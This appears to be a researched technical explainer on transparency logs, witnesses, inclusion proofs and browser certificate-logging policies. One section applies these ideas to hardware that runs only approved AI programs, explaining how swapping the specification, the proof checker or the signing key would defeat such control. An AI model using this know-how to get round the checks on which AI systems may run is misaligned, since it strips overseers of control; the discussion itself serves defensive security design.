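# Devices that reject signatures without proof of public logging

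## Signatures, public logs and the check at the point of use

A digital signature is a short piece of data that the holder of a secret key computes from a file. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the secret key produced the signature from that file. Much everyday computing relies on this check. A phone installs a system update because the update carries its maker's signature. A browser connects to a bank because a certificate authority, a company that vouches for websites, has signed a certificate that ties the bank's name to its key.

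Some devices and programs accept a signature only if it comes with evidence that the signed item is in a public log, an append-only list whose past entries nobody can change without detection. This is meant to make it very hard for anyone to use a signing key secretly, including its rightful owner.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A thief might copy a phone maker's signing key, an employee with access to the key might sign something he shouldn't, or a court might order the company to sign an update that unlocks one person's phone. In each case the signature is valid, and the phone's check cannot distinguish it from the signature on an ordinary update. If the file goes only to the target, nobody else sees it, and the target's phone will accept it.

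The developers of Sigsum, a log for signatures of any kind, designed it with such cases in mind. They compare the targeted attack to what the FBI asked of Apple in the San Bernardino case. They also cite the SolarWinds attack, in which intruders planted malware in a company's software updates, as evidence that attackers do gain control of signing infrastructure.

One remedy is to require signatures from several separate organisations. Cox and Valsorda (2019), in *Secure the Public Go Module Ecosystem*, considered this for the programming language Go, whose tools download packages of other people's code. Three or five organisations would each run a server that certifies packages, and a download would count as genuine if a majority agreed. With five servers, an attacker would have to break into three. They rejected the idea because it costs much more and still doesn't detect a compromise. Someone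 who quietly took over a majority could use false certificates very sparingly, and replacing the source code of a well-chosen target might justify the effort. Cox and Valsorda therefore focused on making compromise visible instead of harder.

### Signer, log, monitor, witness, device

An entry in a Sigsum log takes only 128 bytes. It contains a checksum of the signed data (a fixed-length fingerprint that changes if the data changes), a hash of the signer's public key, and the signature, but not the file itself. A log's operator periodically signs a checkpoint, which contains the current number of entries and a single root hash that depends on all of them. *Witness* (2025), the documentation of a program for checking logs, reproduces a checkpoint from a log for Google's Pixel phones. It consists of the log's name, the size (611 entries), the root hash, and three signatures, one from the log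 and two from outsiders.

The signer signs the file, submits the signature to the log, waits for evidence of logging and then distributes that evidence with the file. The log's operator adds the entry but has no duty to judge it. Monitors read new entries and look for ones that should not be there. The signer is the most natural monitor because it can compare the log with its own release records. Sigsum's introduction for newcomers describes an unexpected entry as good news, because the signer now knows that its signing infrastructure was compromised. A signer acting under compulsion may keep quiet about such an entry, and a dishonest one will, so outsiders must also be able to read the log.

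The log's operator could also take part in the attack by keeping two lists, showing the victim the one with the bad entry and monitors the clean one. Witnesses exist to prevent this attack, called a split view. A witness stores the last checkpoint it saw from each log. When a new checkpoint arrives, the witness requires proof that the log has only grown since then, and adds its own signature, a cosignature, if the proof holds. An honest witness would not cosign both versions of a forked list. A witness does not have to check what the entries contain, so its cosignature is not an endorsement of any of them.

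The device, which comes last, stores a trust policy, a rule that sets which signers, logs and witnesses the device accepts and how many of them it needs.

### The acceptance rule

Put together, these parts allow a device to follow a stricter rule than the ordinary signature check:

> Accept an item only if its signature is valid and the evidence of logging satisfies the device's trust policy.

In Sigsum's version, the device first checks the signature on the data's checksum. It then combines the log entry with the inclusion proof (a short list of hashes) and checks that the result matches the root hash in the checkpoint. Finally, it checks that the checkpoint comes from a log it knows and has enough valid cosignatures.

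How much protection this adds depends on the policy. In a one-page summary, Niels Möller, who works on Sigsum, gives the example of a policy with one log and three witnesses, any two of which must have cosigned. An attacker who already has the signer's key and the log's key, and controls the channel through which updates reach users, would still need the keys of two witnesses. Under *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, a specification by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling for logging website certificates, each client's local policy determines how much evidence to require, in what form, and what to do when it is missing.

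### Why the device has to do the checking

If every honest signer uses a public log but no device checks it, a thief with a stolen key can skip the log and his signature will still work everywhere. Monitors would see a complete record of honest work, with no sign of the theft. Such a log can still be useful, for instance by revealing honest mistakes, but it does not constrain the thief, who is the main threat.

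Once devices refuse unlogged signatures, the thief has to put his file where monitors can find it, corrupt the witnesses, or give up. Laurie and colleagues apply the same reasoning to all certificate authorities (CAs). They intend browsers and similar programs to eventually refuse certificates that appear in no log, "effectively forcing CAs to add all issued certificates to the logs". They expect website owners to push for logging too, since a website breaks when browsers reject its certificate.

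The safe place to check the evidence is at the point of use, when the device decides whether to connect, install, boot or run. An app store or a company's update server could verify the evidence once and spare millions of devices the work, and this would catch accidents. But the attacker in Sigsum's threat model controls the release infrastructure as well as the key, and would bypass any check that ran there.

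A computer should check that its startup code has been logged before running it, because malicious code that is already running can interfere with any later check. Laurie and colleagues instead let a browser proceed on a log's signed promise to include a certificate and confirm afterwards that it was included, which avoids delay and is a reasonable way to catch a dishonest log. If the evidence doesn't arrive, the device has to refuse the code, or "fail closed". Cox and Valsorda made a failed lookup a hard error in Go because an attacker could otherwise block the connection to the log and make every download look genuine.

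Much existing hardware checks signatures but doesn't check for logging. Möller (2025), in *Exploring transparency apps for the Tillitis TKey*, describes a workaround that uses a small signing device whose key signs only data that already has valid evidence of logging. Existing hardware can then reject data that lacks this evidence without being modified, but only if it trusts no other key that would sign such data.

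### Logged does not mean good

If the witnesses are trustworthy, the rule ensures that a monitor "can discover every signed checksum that an end-user would accept", which is the condition Sigsum's designers set for the system to be secure. This does not prevent attacks. Möller says explicitly that the aim is to detect them, with some deterrence as a possible bonus. How much deterrence is hard to say. An intelligence service that wants to keep using a stolen key for years has a lot to lose from a public log entry, but a criminal who needs the key for only one afternoon may not care if the entry is discovered the next day.

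A genuine log entry may still be harmful. Laurie and colleagues write that their logs neither prevent nor detect wrongly issued certificates, and that detection depends on interested parties, such as domain owners, monitoring the logs. The proof of logging that a browser checks is evidence that those parties have had some time to notice a bad certificate and act, but not that any of them looked.

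Sometimes nobody notices a wrongly issued certificate in the public logs, or not for a long time. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a certificate authority called Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a public service run by the internet company Cloudflare that translates website names into network addresses. Cloudflare had not authorised any of them. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) says the company learned of them from outside reports in September 2025, about a year and a half after the first was issued. One public report, Zhang's *Mis-issued Certificates for SAN iPAddress:1.1.1.1 by Fina RDC 2020* (2025), identified three certificates that were still valid that day. Cloudflare had no evidence that anyone had exploited the certificates. Akamai's *Certificate Chaos and the Case for Automated Posture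 Management* blames the delay on Cloudflare's reliance on manual log reviews. Akamai is arguing for automated tools, so its diagnosis should be treated with some caution, but the dates show that even a large, technically expert company can miss log entries about its own address for more than a year.

Anyone monitoring a Sigsum log also has to know which public keys matter, and may need to know where to find the data behind each checksum. The log may not contain this information. If a signer logs a checksum and never publishes the file, the monitor can see that someone used the key but not what they signed. A second entry in a month would be suspicious even without the file if the company normally signs one release a month, but an extra entry would probably go unnoticed at a company that signs hundreds a day.

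### Hardware that runs only what someone has approved

The same problem arises in proposals for controlling advanced AI. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, propose chips that refuse to run a program unless it carries a mathematical proof that it meets a formal specification. Finding such a proof may take a very capable AI, but checking one is easy, and they point to a proof checker for the mathematical language Metamath that is only 300 lines long. An AI could therefore write both the program and its proof while people kept control of the specification and the proof checker. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a broader family of such schemes with three components: a mathematical model of the world, a safety specification that defines which effects on that world are acceptable, and a verifier that establishes whether the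 AI system complies. Ideally, they write, "collective deliberation" would settle the criteria in the specification. These are research proposals, and Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that some of the components do not exist yet.

A proof shows only that a program meets a particular specification. Anyone who could substitute an empty specification, which every program satisfies, could produce valid proofs for any program, and anyone who could substitute a checker that always answers yes would not need proofs. Tegmark and Omohundro foresee a need for rules about changing the rules, for example a fixed voting procedure for updates. But people vote outside the chip, so the result has to reach it as data, most simply as a signed statement that a specification with a given checksum now applies. Whoever holds the key for signing those statements decides, in effect, which AI systems can run. As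 with a phone maker's key, a thief can steal it and a government can compel its use. If the chip also required proof that the statement had been publicly logged, a substituted specification could not take effect anywhere without an entry that others could find, unless the attacker also corrupted enough witnesses.

### Connected, intermittently connected and air-gapped devices

How much the rule protects a device depends on what information the device can get for itself. A connected device can query the log directly. The Go command does so when a developer adds or upgrades a package, and it keeps the latest checkpoint it has seen to compare with the next one. Cox and Valsorda explain that this complicates an attack, because a server that has shown a victim a forked log must keep showing that fork to the victim, and to nobody else, or the comparison fails and leaves cryptographic proof of the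 compromise. A connected device can also receive notice that someone has withdrawn an approval.

A laptop that spends weeks offline, or a server that its owners connect once a month for updates, must rely on the data it already holds between connections. The evidence therefore travels with the file in a proof bundle, which contains the signature, the inclusion proof, the checkpoint and any cosignatures. Sigsum works this way for all devices, including connected ones. The signer gathers the evidence beforehand and the device makes no extra network connection, so the check still works after the log has shut down. Sigsum's designers acknowledge a drawback, which is that the proof can be no more convincing than the checkpoint it leads to. A device that reconnects can compensate by fetching a newer checkpoint and a current list of withdrawn approvals, but by then it may have been running the wrong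 software for a month.

An air-gapped device has no network connection, so people carry data to it on physical media. It can check a proof bundle as well as any other device, because the calculation needs nothing from outside. But it cannot fetch a newer checkpoint or compare its checkpoints with those of other devices, so the witnesses' cosignatures are its only protection against a split view. If a monitor raises an alarm after the device has accepted a file, someone has to bring the warning on a disk or memory stick, and the person who decides what to bring may be the one who misused the key.

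## The evidence of logging that a device can check by itself

A device with no connection has to decide from the proof bundle alone. Some bundles contain only a log operator's signed promise to add the item. Others contain an inclusion proof and a checkpoint signed by the log, and the best ones add witnesses' cosignatures on that checkpoint. The evidence a device demands determines how much more an attacker who already has the signer's key needs to make it accept an item that no monitor will ever see.

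### A promise to log

*Certificate Transparency* (RFC 6962, 2013), an earlier specification by Laurie and colleagues, introduced the promise of later logging for website certificates. When a certificate arrives, the log's operator immediately returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), a promise to add the certificate to the log within a stated time. Browsers still accept SCTs as evidence.

A valid SCT shows that someone with the log's key signed a promise to log the item. To get an unlogged item past the check, an attacker needs either an operator who will break that promise or a copy of the operator's key, but doesn't need to forge any part of the log. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2015) estimates that an attacker could defeat the whole system for website certificates with the keys of any one certificate authority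 and any two logs.

An honest operator can also break a promise by accident, for example if a server fails after signing the SCT but before adding the entry. A connected client can detect this by requesting an inclusion proof after the deadline. An isolated device can't request one, so it can't check whether the operator kept the promise.

### An inclusion proof, worked through

An inclusion proof shows that the entry is already in the list. It relies on a hash function, SHA-256, which turns input of any length into 32 bytes. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same output. RFC 6962 arranges the entries along the bottom of a binary tree (a Merkle tree) and computes hashes upwards by two rules:

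```
leaf hash = SHA-256(0x00 || entry)
node hash = SHA-256(0x01 || left || right)
```

The sign `||` means "followed by", and 0x00 and 0x01 are single bytes. According to the documentation of a Go library for these logs on pkg.go.dev (2025), the extra byte provides "second preimage resistance". Without it, an attacker could hash a malicious entry and some filler, join the two hashes into a 64-byte string, and submit that string as an ordinary entry. Monitors would see 64 meaningless bytes, but the hash of those bytes would also be the hash of the node above the malicious entry and the filler. The attacker could then extend the proof downwards by one level to make it appear that the malicious entry was in the log. The different first bytes prevent this by giving the 64-byte entry a different hash from the node.

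In a log with eight entries, d0 to d7, the leaf hashes are h0 to h7, and n45, for example, is the node above h4 and h5.

```
                    root
             /                \
         n0123                n4567
        /     \              /     \
      n01     n23          n45     n67
     /  \    /  \         /  \    /  \
    h0  h1  h2  h3       h4  h5  h6  h7
```

A device has received d5 and holds a checkpoint with the root hash. The inclusion proof consists of the entry's index, 5, and three hashes: h4, n67 and n0123. The device computes

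```
h5    = SHA-256(0x00 || d5)
n45   = SHA-256(0x01 || h4 || h5)
n4567 = SHA-256(0x01 || n45 || n67)
root  = SHA-256(0x01 || n0123 || n4567)
```

and compares the last result with the root hash in the checkpoint. The index determines the order in each pair. In binary, 5 is 101. Reading from the right, a 1 means that the supplied hash goes on the left and a 0 that it goes on the right. The device never sees the other seven entries. If someone changes a single letter of d5, h5 changes and so does everything above it, and the attacker would have to find other hashes that lead from the altered entry to the same root. That is as hard as breaking SHA-256.

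The number of entries in a log is usually not a power of two. The first draft of RFC 6962 (2012) handles this by splitting the list at the largest power of two smaller than its length, then splitting each part the same way. A log of nine entries becomes a tree of eight with a single entry beside it, and the proof for the ninth entry is one hash.

Sigsum's manual shows this on a real log. When the log has three entries, the proof for the third is a single hash, beginning ede77b77, which covers the first two entries. After a fourth entry is added, the proof for the fourth has two hashes, the leaf hash of the third entry and ede77b77 again. The hash ede77b77 is the same in both proofs because the first two entries haven't changed.

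### What the log's operator can still forge

If the log is honest, an inclusion proof shows that the operator has already added the entry, not just promised to, because the operator signs the checkpoint after adding it. *Building a Transparent Keyserver* (Valsorda, 2025) lists the use of inclusion proofs instead of promises among the main differences between newer logs and those for website certificates. Rekor, the log of the signing service Sigstore, has also switched from promises to inclusion proofs.

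A dishonest log operator, or a thief with the log's key, can still deceive an isolated device with little effort. He can invent thirty random hashes, compute the root that they produce together with his malicious entry, and sign that root as the checkpoint of a log with a billion entries, without building such a log. The device's calculation will match the signed root. So, as before, the attacker needs the log operator's cooperation or the log's key.

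The forgery does leave better evidence. Under *tlog checkpoint*, a common specification for the checkpoint format, a log must never sign two inconsistent checkpoints. Two signed checkpoints with the same size and different root hashes therefore prove misconduct without further investigation. But someone needs both checkpoints to show this, and the only copy of the false one may be on the victim's device.

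### Why the cosignatures have to travel with the item

Connected devices can exchange the checkpoints they have seen, which is called gossip. Syta and colleagues consider a victim who can't do this because the attacker controls the victim's network, as a government that runs the internet provider might. The attacker can block access to honest logs indefinitely.

Al-Bassam and Meiklejohn (2017) make the same objection in *Contour*, a paper on logging software packages, and add that the attacker may only have to wait. The gossip scheme proposed for website certificates keeps a pool of fixed size, so old items eventually drop out. After that, nobody will compare the false checkpoint with the real one. In the 2024 talk *Modern Transparency Logs*, Valsorda also dismisses both gossip and comparison with a device's own past checkpoints as protection where an attacker can compromise the whole system.

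Syta and colleagues therefore have the comparison done before the statement reaches the device. The authority sends each statement to a group of independent witnesses, collects their cosignatures and attaches them. The device knows the witnesses' public keys and refuses a statement with fewer than W valid cosignatures, so cutting off its connection does not help an attacker. An attacker who has stolen the authority's key must either obtain the keys of W witnesses as well, which is implausible if W is large and the witnesses are diverse, or submit the false statement to at least one honest witness, who may publish it.

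The witnesses in this scheme see the statement itself, while those in Sigsum and related systems see only a checkpoint and a consistency proof. In the tree above, a witness that had cosigned the log at four entries would have stored the root at that time, n0123. To show that the log of eight entries only adds to those four, the operator sends the hash n4567. The witness combines the two hashes and checks that the result is the new root. It never receives the entries, so exposing a bad entry still depends on monitors.

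This is also why a device should check the log's own signature, even if it puts all its trust in the witnesses. Valid proof of logging is useless if nobody monitors the log, and a contributor to the Sigsum mailing list notes that even honest witnesses might cosign an arbitrary, unmonitored log.

### How many witnesses must be dishonest

If the device requires cosignatures from two witnesses out of three, whether an attacker must corrupt two depends on what the monitors require.

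If a device accepts any three cosignatures out of ten, a dishonest log operator could show one version of the list to three witnesses and another to the other seven. Each witness would see a list that only grows, so all ten would cosign in good faith. A commenter called agwa raised this problem in a discussion of Valsorda's keyserver post. Monitors therefore have to insist on checkpoints that at least eight of the ten have cosigned. Since eight and three add up to more than ten, at least one witness would have to cosign both versions for a device and a monitor to accept different ones, and an honest witness would not do that.

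If there are n witnesses, and the device requires k cosignatures while monitors require m, the attacker has to corrupt k + m − n witnesses, which is the smallest possible overlap between the two groups of cosigners. With three witnesses, and two cosignatures required on both sides, one corrupt witness is enough. If the monitors require all three, the attacker needs two. Möller's count of two stolen witness keys for a two-of-three policy therefore assumes either that the attacker keeps the false checkpoint away from honest witnesses or that monitors react when any witness's cosignature is missing. In the same message on the Sigsum mailing list, Möller writes that monitors have to know the witness policy, and gives the example of one witness that disappears from a monitor's view. But witnesses also disappear for reasons other than an attack, such as a power cut.

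Adding witnesses makes a successful conspiracy harder. Syta and colleagues calculate that if more than 3,000 witnesses check each new entry, even 1,000 conspirators among them couldn't present two histories of the log.

Monitors also need recent checkpoints, since a log's operator could hide a new entry by continuing to serve an old checkpoint. The first version of Valsorda's monitoring program did not check that checkpoints were recent. He suggests a fix of about fifteen lines that checks the time in each witness's cosignature.

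### A Sigsum proof, field by field

Sigsum stores all this evidence in a short text file, with these fields:

| Field | Contents | Use on the device |
|---|---|---|
| `version` | Number of the file format, now 2 | Tells the program how to read the rest |
| `log` | Hash of the log's public key | Identifies the log in the trust policy |
| `leaf` | Hash of the signer's public key, then the signer's signature | Identifies the signer; the signature must match the file |
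| `size`, `root_hash` | The checkpoint | Target of the inclusion proof |
| `signature` | The log's signature on the checkpoint | Must be valid under the log's key |
| `cosignature`, one per witness | Hash of the witness's key, a time, a signature | Counts towards the quorum |
| `leaf_index` | The entry's position, counted from 0 | Determines left and right |
| `node_hash`, one per level | The hashes of the inclusion proof | Lead from the entry to the root |

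The table doesn't include the file's checksum, which the device computes by applying SHA-256 twice to its copy of the file. The device uses this checksum to rebuild the log entry, so a proof for a different file fails two checks, first the signer's signature and then the root hash.

The example in Möller's one-page summary proves that entry 5,056, the newest, is in a log of 5,057 entries. A proof in a log of that size can need thirteen hashes, but this one needs only five because the newest entry sits beside large complete subtrees. The example's cosignature includes the time at which the witness claims to have cosigned, 1744717315 seconds after the start of 1970, which is 15 April 2025. According to a message on the Sigsum mailing list, a witness asserts that it has observed this tree published by this log, that the tree was the latest it had seen from the log at that time, and that the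 tree includes every entry it has ever cosigned there. A device that verifies a proof mainly needs the first assertion. The third matters to monitors because it means that no cosigned entry can later drop out of the log.

The device can't take the keys or the quorum from the proof, since the attacker may have written the proof. They come from the trust policy, another text file. A policy of the kind in Sigsum's *Getting started* has this structure, with the keys left out:

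```
log      (public key)   (address)
witness  A   (public key)
witness  B   (public key)
witness  C   (public key)
group    enough   2   A B C
quorum   enough
```

The `log` line names a log that the device accepts. Only submitters and monitors need the log's address, so an isolated device can ignore it. The three `witness` lines give each witness a name and a key. The `group` line defines a condition called "enough", which any two of A, B and C satisfy, and the last line makes that condition the device's quorum. Replacing the 2 with `all` would require every member. If the last line is `quorum none`, the device accepts an inclusion proof with only the log's signature, so a thief who has both the signer's and the log's keys can forge everything the device checks.

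Anyone who can edit the policy file can defeat the system without tampering with a log. Sigsum's tools have built-in policies that users select by name, but a policy file with the same name in a certain directory on the computer overrides the built-in one. This is convenient for an administrator, but a device that is supposed to resist its administrator would have to store the policy where he can't change it.

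The signer's machine can be offline too. Sigsum's submission tool can sign a request there and write it to a file, which someone then carries to a connected computer and submits. In the *Getting started* example, the proof comes back after about ten seconds.

### Spicy signatures and the tlog-proof format

Valsorda jokingly calls such bundles "spicy signatures" because a program can handle them like ordinary signatures. It receives a file and a small piece of evidence, checks them using a public key or a policy, and gets a yes or a no.

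Developers have since agreed on a common file format for this, called tlog-proof, through C2SP, a project that publishes cryptographic specifications. The first line names the format and version. After that, the file lists the entry's index, the hashes of the inclusion proof (one per line), a blank line, and the complete checkpoint with its signatures. The file can also include application-specific data.

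Valsorda's example is a server where people look up the encryption key for an email address. The server's operator also runs the log and decides what goes into it, so the proof, unlike a Sigsum proof, contains no separate signature from an author. In the first version of Valsorda's program, the client checks only the log's signature, so the operator alone can get a false key accepted by using a private checkpoint. If the client also requires cosignatures, the operator needs enough witnesses to cosign that checkpoint. Valsorda's format uses the optional data for a cryptographic proof that lets the log store a scrambled form of each email address, so that nobody can read the addresses from the log.

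For isolated hardware, keeping the signer separate from the log matters more than which of the two formats is used. If they are separate, a thief who has only the log's key can't produce an item that the device will accept.

### How large the evidence is

An inclusion proof in a log of n entries contains at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ hashes of 32 bytes each, so doubling the log adds one hash to the maximum. For a log of 2³⁰ entries, a little over a billion, the hashes take up at most 30 × 32 = 960 bytes.

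Sigsum uses Ed25519 signatures, which take 64 bytes each. A bundle with five signatures (one from the authority that approved the item, one from the log and three from witnesses) needs another 320 bytes for them. This brings the total to 1,280 bytes, not counting the root hash and some names, numbers and times. To check the bundle, the device computes 31 hashes for the inclusion proof and verifies the five signatures, which is easy even for a small chip.

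A sufficiently large quantum computer could calculate an Ed25519 secret key from the public key. Designers should probably allow for that possibility in hardware that has to work for fifteen or twenty years with keys that nobody can replace. ML-DSA-44 is a newer signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, but each signature takes 2,420 bytes.

| Part of the bundle | Ed25519 | ML-DSA-44 |
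|---|---|---|
| 30 hashes | 960 bytes | 960 bytes |
| 5 signatures | 320 bytes | 12,100 bytes |
| Total | 1,280 bytes | 13,060 bytes |

The hashes stay the same because quantum computers offer no comparable shortcut against SHA-256. Thirteen kilobytes is negligible on a memory stick but may be a nuisance for a boot loader with very little memory, which also has to store larger public keys. Items that share a checkpoint can share its signatures, so ten approvals delivered together would need about 43 kilobytes instead of 131.

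The newer specifications already reflect this change. An April 2026 copy of *tlog checkpoint* recommends ML-DSA-44 for a log's own signature. On the web, signature size has become a reason to give up promises (SCTs), because browser rules often require two or more per certificate, each with its own signature, according to the IETF, the body that publishes internet standards. The IETF's draft *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026) would replace SCTs with a certificate that consists of the authority's signature, cosignatures and an inclusion proof. If browsers adopt it, the evidence they check would look much like a Sigsum proof.

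Syta and colleagues worried about size for a different reason, which was that they wanted thousands of witnesses. They write that listing the cosignatures is practical for tens of witnesses and perhaps a few hundred. Beyond that, their protocol CoSi merges them into one collective signature of about 100 bytes, with a note of which witnesses were missing. In their tests, 8,000 simulated witnesses with 200-millisecond network delays between them produced a collective signature in about two seconds. For three witnesses, the saving is negligible. CoSi also doesn't help with the 13 kilobytes, because it merges Schnorr signatures, which a quantum computer could also forge.

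### A blockchain in place of witnesses

Any quorum rule assumes that the witnesses are different parties. Al-Bassam and Meiklejohn object to CoSi because somebody has to select the witnesses and make sure that one party isn't posing as many. Their system, Contour, uses Bitcoin as the public log instead. A software distributor collects any number of packages under one root hash and records it in a 235-byte Bitcoin transaction. The user's computer checks that the package belongs to that root and that the transaction is in a Bitcoin block. Al-Bassam and Meiklejohn estimated that this would cost under 17 dollars a day for Debian, a large collection of free software, at the Bitcoin price of the time. To show a victim a false history, an attacker has to produce false blocks, which takes an enormous amount of computation. An attacker who controls the victim's connection can still withhold new blocks,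 and so can whoever carries data to an air-gapped device. Without outside information, the device also can't tell how much computation a current block should represent. A later experiment by a developer called losfair, *Witnessing Sigstore's transparency log from the Ethereum blockchain*, keeps the ordinary log and uses a program on a blockchain as a witness. The program accepts a new checkpoint only with a consistency proof and the operator's signature.

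### The witnesses that exist today

Valsorda's talk calls the witness network "the part of a transparency system you can't build alone". In 2026 the network is still small, and most of its members describe their services as tests.

The most complete policy for ordinary use comes from Sigsum. *Named policies for Sigsum* (Rudberg, 2026) describes its first production policy, which has two logs and three witnesses. Glasklar Teknik, Mullvad VPN and Tillitis each run one witness. All three companies have the same parent company, which Rudberg acknowledges as a weakness. A court order or a change of ownership at the parent could affect the whole quorum at once.

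Google's TrustFabric team, which develops software for logs, has distributed 15 small witness devices called ArmoredWitnesses to custodians it trusts. But Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes the team as the single "reputational unit" behind all 15, so a cautious policy would count them as one witness. The team also runs witnesses on Google's servers. In April 2026, Transparency.dev listed these as best-effort development and staging services, with a production witness still in preparation.

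IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* page lists a testing witness and a staging witness, both with Ed25519 and ML-DSA keys. IPng has tested the staging witness with 50,000 logs and 600 requests per second, which suggests that the network isn't small for lack of computing power. Its production witness has no launch date. IPng plans to support the existing two until December 2029 and change the keys every year, which is awkward for a device whose witness keys nobody can update. Geomys, a company of open-source maintainers, runs another staging witness. According to its page *The Navigli Staging Witness*, the witness runs the latest development version of its software, so bugs are fairly likely, and nobody is paged when it fails.

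A hardware maker can already test a cosigned design with several operators. If its product has to rely on three production witnesses with different owners for ten years, the maker would probably have to negotiate those commitments itself. TrustFabric invites enquiries about witnessing with a guaranteed level of service but publishes no terms.

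## Browsers that require signed promises from certificate logs

Web browsers run the most widely used logging check, and they accept the weakest kind of evidence, a log's promise (SCT). According to a Stanford lecture, a certificate authority submits a precertificate, which contains the details of the certificate it is about to issue, to the logs. Each log returns an SCT. The authority copies the SCTs into the final certificate and gives it to the website's owner, who doesn't need to know that logs exist. A website can also send SCTs separately during the handshake, the exchange of messages that sets up an encrypted connection. Stark, Sleevi and colleagues (2019) found in *Does Certificate Transparency Break the Web?* that 48% of the SCTs Chrome received in one week of 2018 arrived in the handshake, mostly from a few large organisations. Nearly all the others were embedded in certificates.

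### Chrome's rule

Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* gives every log a state. Qualified, Usable and ReadOnly all mean that Chrome currently recognises the log. Retired means that Chrome recognised it until a certain date. With "current" standing for the first three states, the decision goes like this:

Chrome ignores any signed certificate timestamp (SCT) without a valid signature from a log on its list. It also ignores an SCT from a retired log unless the earliest SCT presented is older than the log's retirement.

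2. Embedded SCTs:
      N = 2 if the certificate's lifetime is 180 days or less, otherwise 3
      Accept if (a) at least one SCT comes from a current log, and
                (b) the SCTs come from at least N different logs,
                    current or retired, and
                (c) those logs have at least two different operators.

3. SCTs sent in the handshake:
      Accept if at least two come from current logs
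      with different operators.

4. Otherwise, refuse the certificate.
```

Chrome used to accept SCTs by a third route, inside an OCSP response, which is an authority's signed statement that it hasn't revoked a certificate. In *Change to Chrome's CT policy*, DeBlasio (2026) announced that Chrome would stop accepting SCTs delivered this way in version 148, due on 5 May 2026. Far fewer than one handshake in ten million still relied on them.

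Suppose an authority issues a 90-day certificate on 1 June 2026 with embedded SCTs from log A, run by operator X, and log B, run by operator Y. Google retires log A on 1 July. When Chrome checks the certificate on 1 August, log B is current, which satisfies (a). Log A still counts towards (b) because it issued its SCT before it was retired, so the certificate has the two logs it needs, and their operators, X and Y, satisfy (c). Chrome accepts the certificate. If the website had sent the same two SCTs in the handshake instead, Chrome would have refused them, because only one comes from a current log.

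Now suppose the authority issues a 190-day certificate with embedded SCTs from logs B and C, which are both current and have different operators. Chrome refuses it because a certificate with that lifetime needs embedded SCTs from three logs. A third log run by Y would be enough, since two operators are enough for any lifetime. The website's owner could also fix this without a new certificate by sending two suitable SCTs in the handshake, where the number required doesn't depend on the certificate's lifetime. Soon, few new certificates will need three logs. According to Encryption Consulting, an industry agreement cut the maximum lifetime of public certificates to 200 days in March 2026 and will cut it to 100 days in March 2027.

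The lenient treatment of retired logs protects websites whose owners have done nothing wrong. A server can fetch new SCTs for the handshake at any time, but replacing an embedded SCT requires replacing the certificate. In February 2018, Stark and colleagues calculated that if Chrome disqualified two logs, Google Pilot and Symantec CT, 458 of the 10,000 most popular websites would need new certificates or new SCTs, or 12% of those that complied with Chrome's policy.

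Logs can fail, as one run by the company Venafi did in February 2017. After an outage at Amazon's cloud service, it published a view based on an out-of-date backup, which contradicted what it had published before. An outside researcher's monitoring software detected the contradiction. Chrome disqualified the log from that point on, which affected fewer than 2,000 certificates. Continuing to accept a log's older SCTs is dangerous if someone steals its key, because the thief can sign SCTs with old dates. In that case, Chrome can reject all of the log's SCTs. By the time of Stark and colleagues' study, Chrome had done this once, to a log that hardly anyone used.

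### Apple, Firefox and Android

Wilson (2021), in *Apple's Next CT Policy Update*, announced that Apple's devices would require the same number of logs as Chrome, two for a certificate lifetime of up to 180 days and three for a longer one, with at least one embedded SCT from a currently approved log. Apple counts at most one SCT per operator for the shorter lifetimes and two for the longer, so a certificate always needs SCTs from at least two operators, as under Chrome's rule. Apple didn't enforce the operator limit technically at first. The rule applies to apps as well as Safari, so an app can be cut off from its own servers if their certificate doesn't comply.

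The two companies keep separate lists of logs, as Ristić (2022) points out in *Chrome Removes "One Google Log" Requirement from Its CT Policy*. An authority therefore has to choose logs on both lists, and authorities still make mistakes. Twice a year they have to switch to new logs, because each log accepts only certificates that expire within a certain period. *Certificate Authorities Are Once Again Issuing Certificates That Don't Work* (2025) reports that in a single week during one such switch, 16 authorities issued certificates that failed in some or all of the main browsers.

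Firefox now enforces a similar requirement, and Android has offered the check to apps since version 16.

### How Chrome introduced the requirement

In 2011, a widely trusted certificate authority improperly issued a certificate for Google's domains, and attackers used it to intercept the connections of internet users in Iran. Laurie and colleagues published their specification for certificate logs two years later. Chrome would have blocked most of the web if it had immediately refused every certificate without signed promises from logs, called SCTs, so Google first required SCTs only for small groups of certificates.

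Chrome first required SCTs in early 2015, for extended-validation certificates, for which the authority checks the owner's legal identity. Chrome displayed the owner's name beside the web address. If the SCTs were missing, it removed the name but still loaded the page. Google had announced this in September 2013, yet most authorities didn't start embedding SCTs until the month before the deadline. To avoid penalizing websites for the delay, Chrome included a list of older certificates that were already in the logs. The list initially covered more than 70% of connections with extended-validation certificates, and the share that lost the name never exceeded 4%.

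In 2016, Chrome began to block new certificates from Symantec, an authority that had issued certificates improperly, unless they had valid SCTs. Several popular websites broke because they had accidentally chosen a Symantec option that removed full domain names from the logged copy of the certificate. The option was meant for private internal domains, and Chrome rejected the resulting SCTs. Logging failures made up 1.2% of all certificate errors in Chrome in the week ending 9 September 2016, and 0.3% five weeks later. From September 2017, any website could ask Chrome to require SCTs for its own certificates.

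The general requirement came in late July 2018 with Chrome 68 and covered all public certificates issued after 30 April that year. Stark and colleagues measured the effects before and after:

| | Week ending 1 February 2018 | Week ending 2 September 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Connections that had to comply or be blocked | Certain authorities and volunteers only | 42.6% of connections |
| Share of these that complied | 100.0% (rounded) | 99.5% |
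| Logging failures as a share of full-page certificate errors | 0.02% | 3.4% |

In the September week, Chrome therefore blocked about one connection in 500. Some of these would have fetched only an advertisement or a tracking image, but others a whole page or a script that the page needed. Stark and colleagues call the breakage minimal. Six of the eight worked at Google, but the figures support that judgement, given how much of the web the requirement covered. They say the requirement succeeded partly because a small number of authorities could do the work for all their customers. Key pinning, an earlier defence, required each website's owner to configure it correctly. Few did, and Google decided to drop it.

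The cut-off date let anyone who stole a certificate authority's key avoid the requirement by dating a new certificate before May 2018. Chrome's current policy has no exemption for old certificates.

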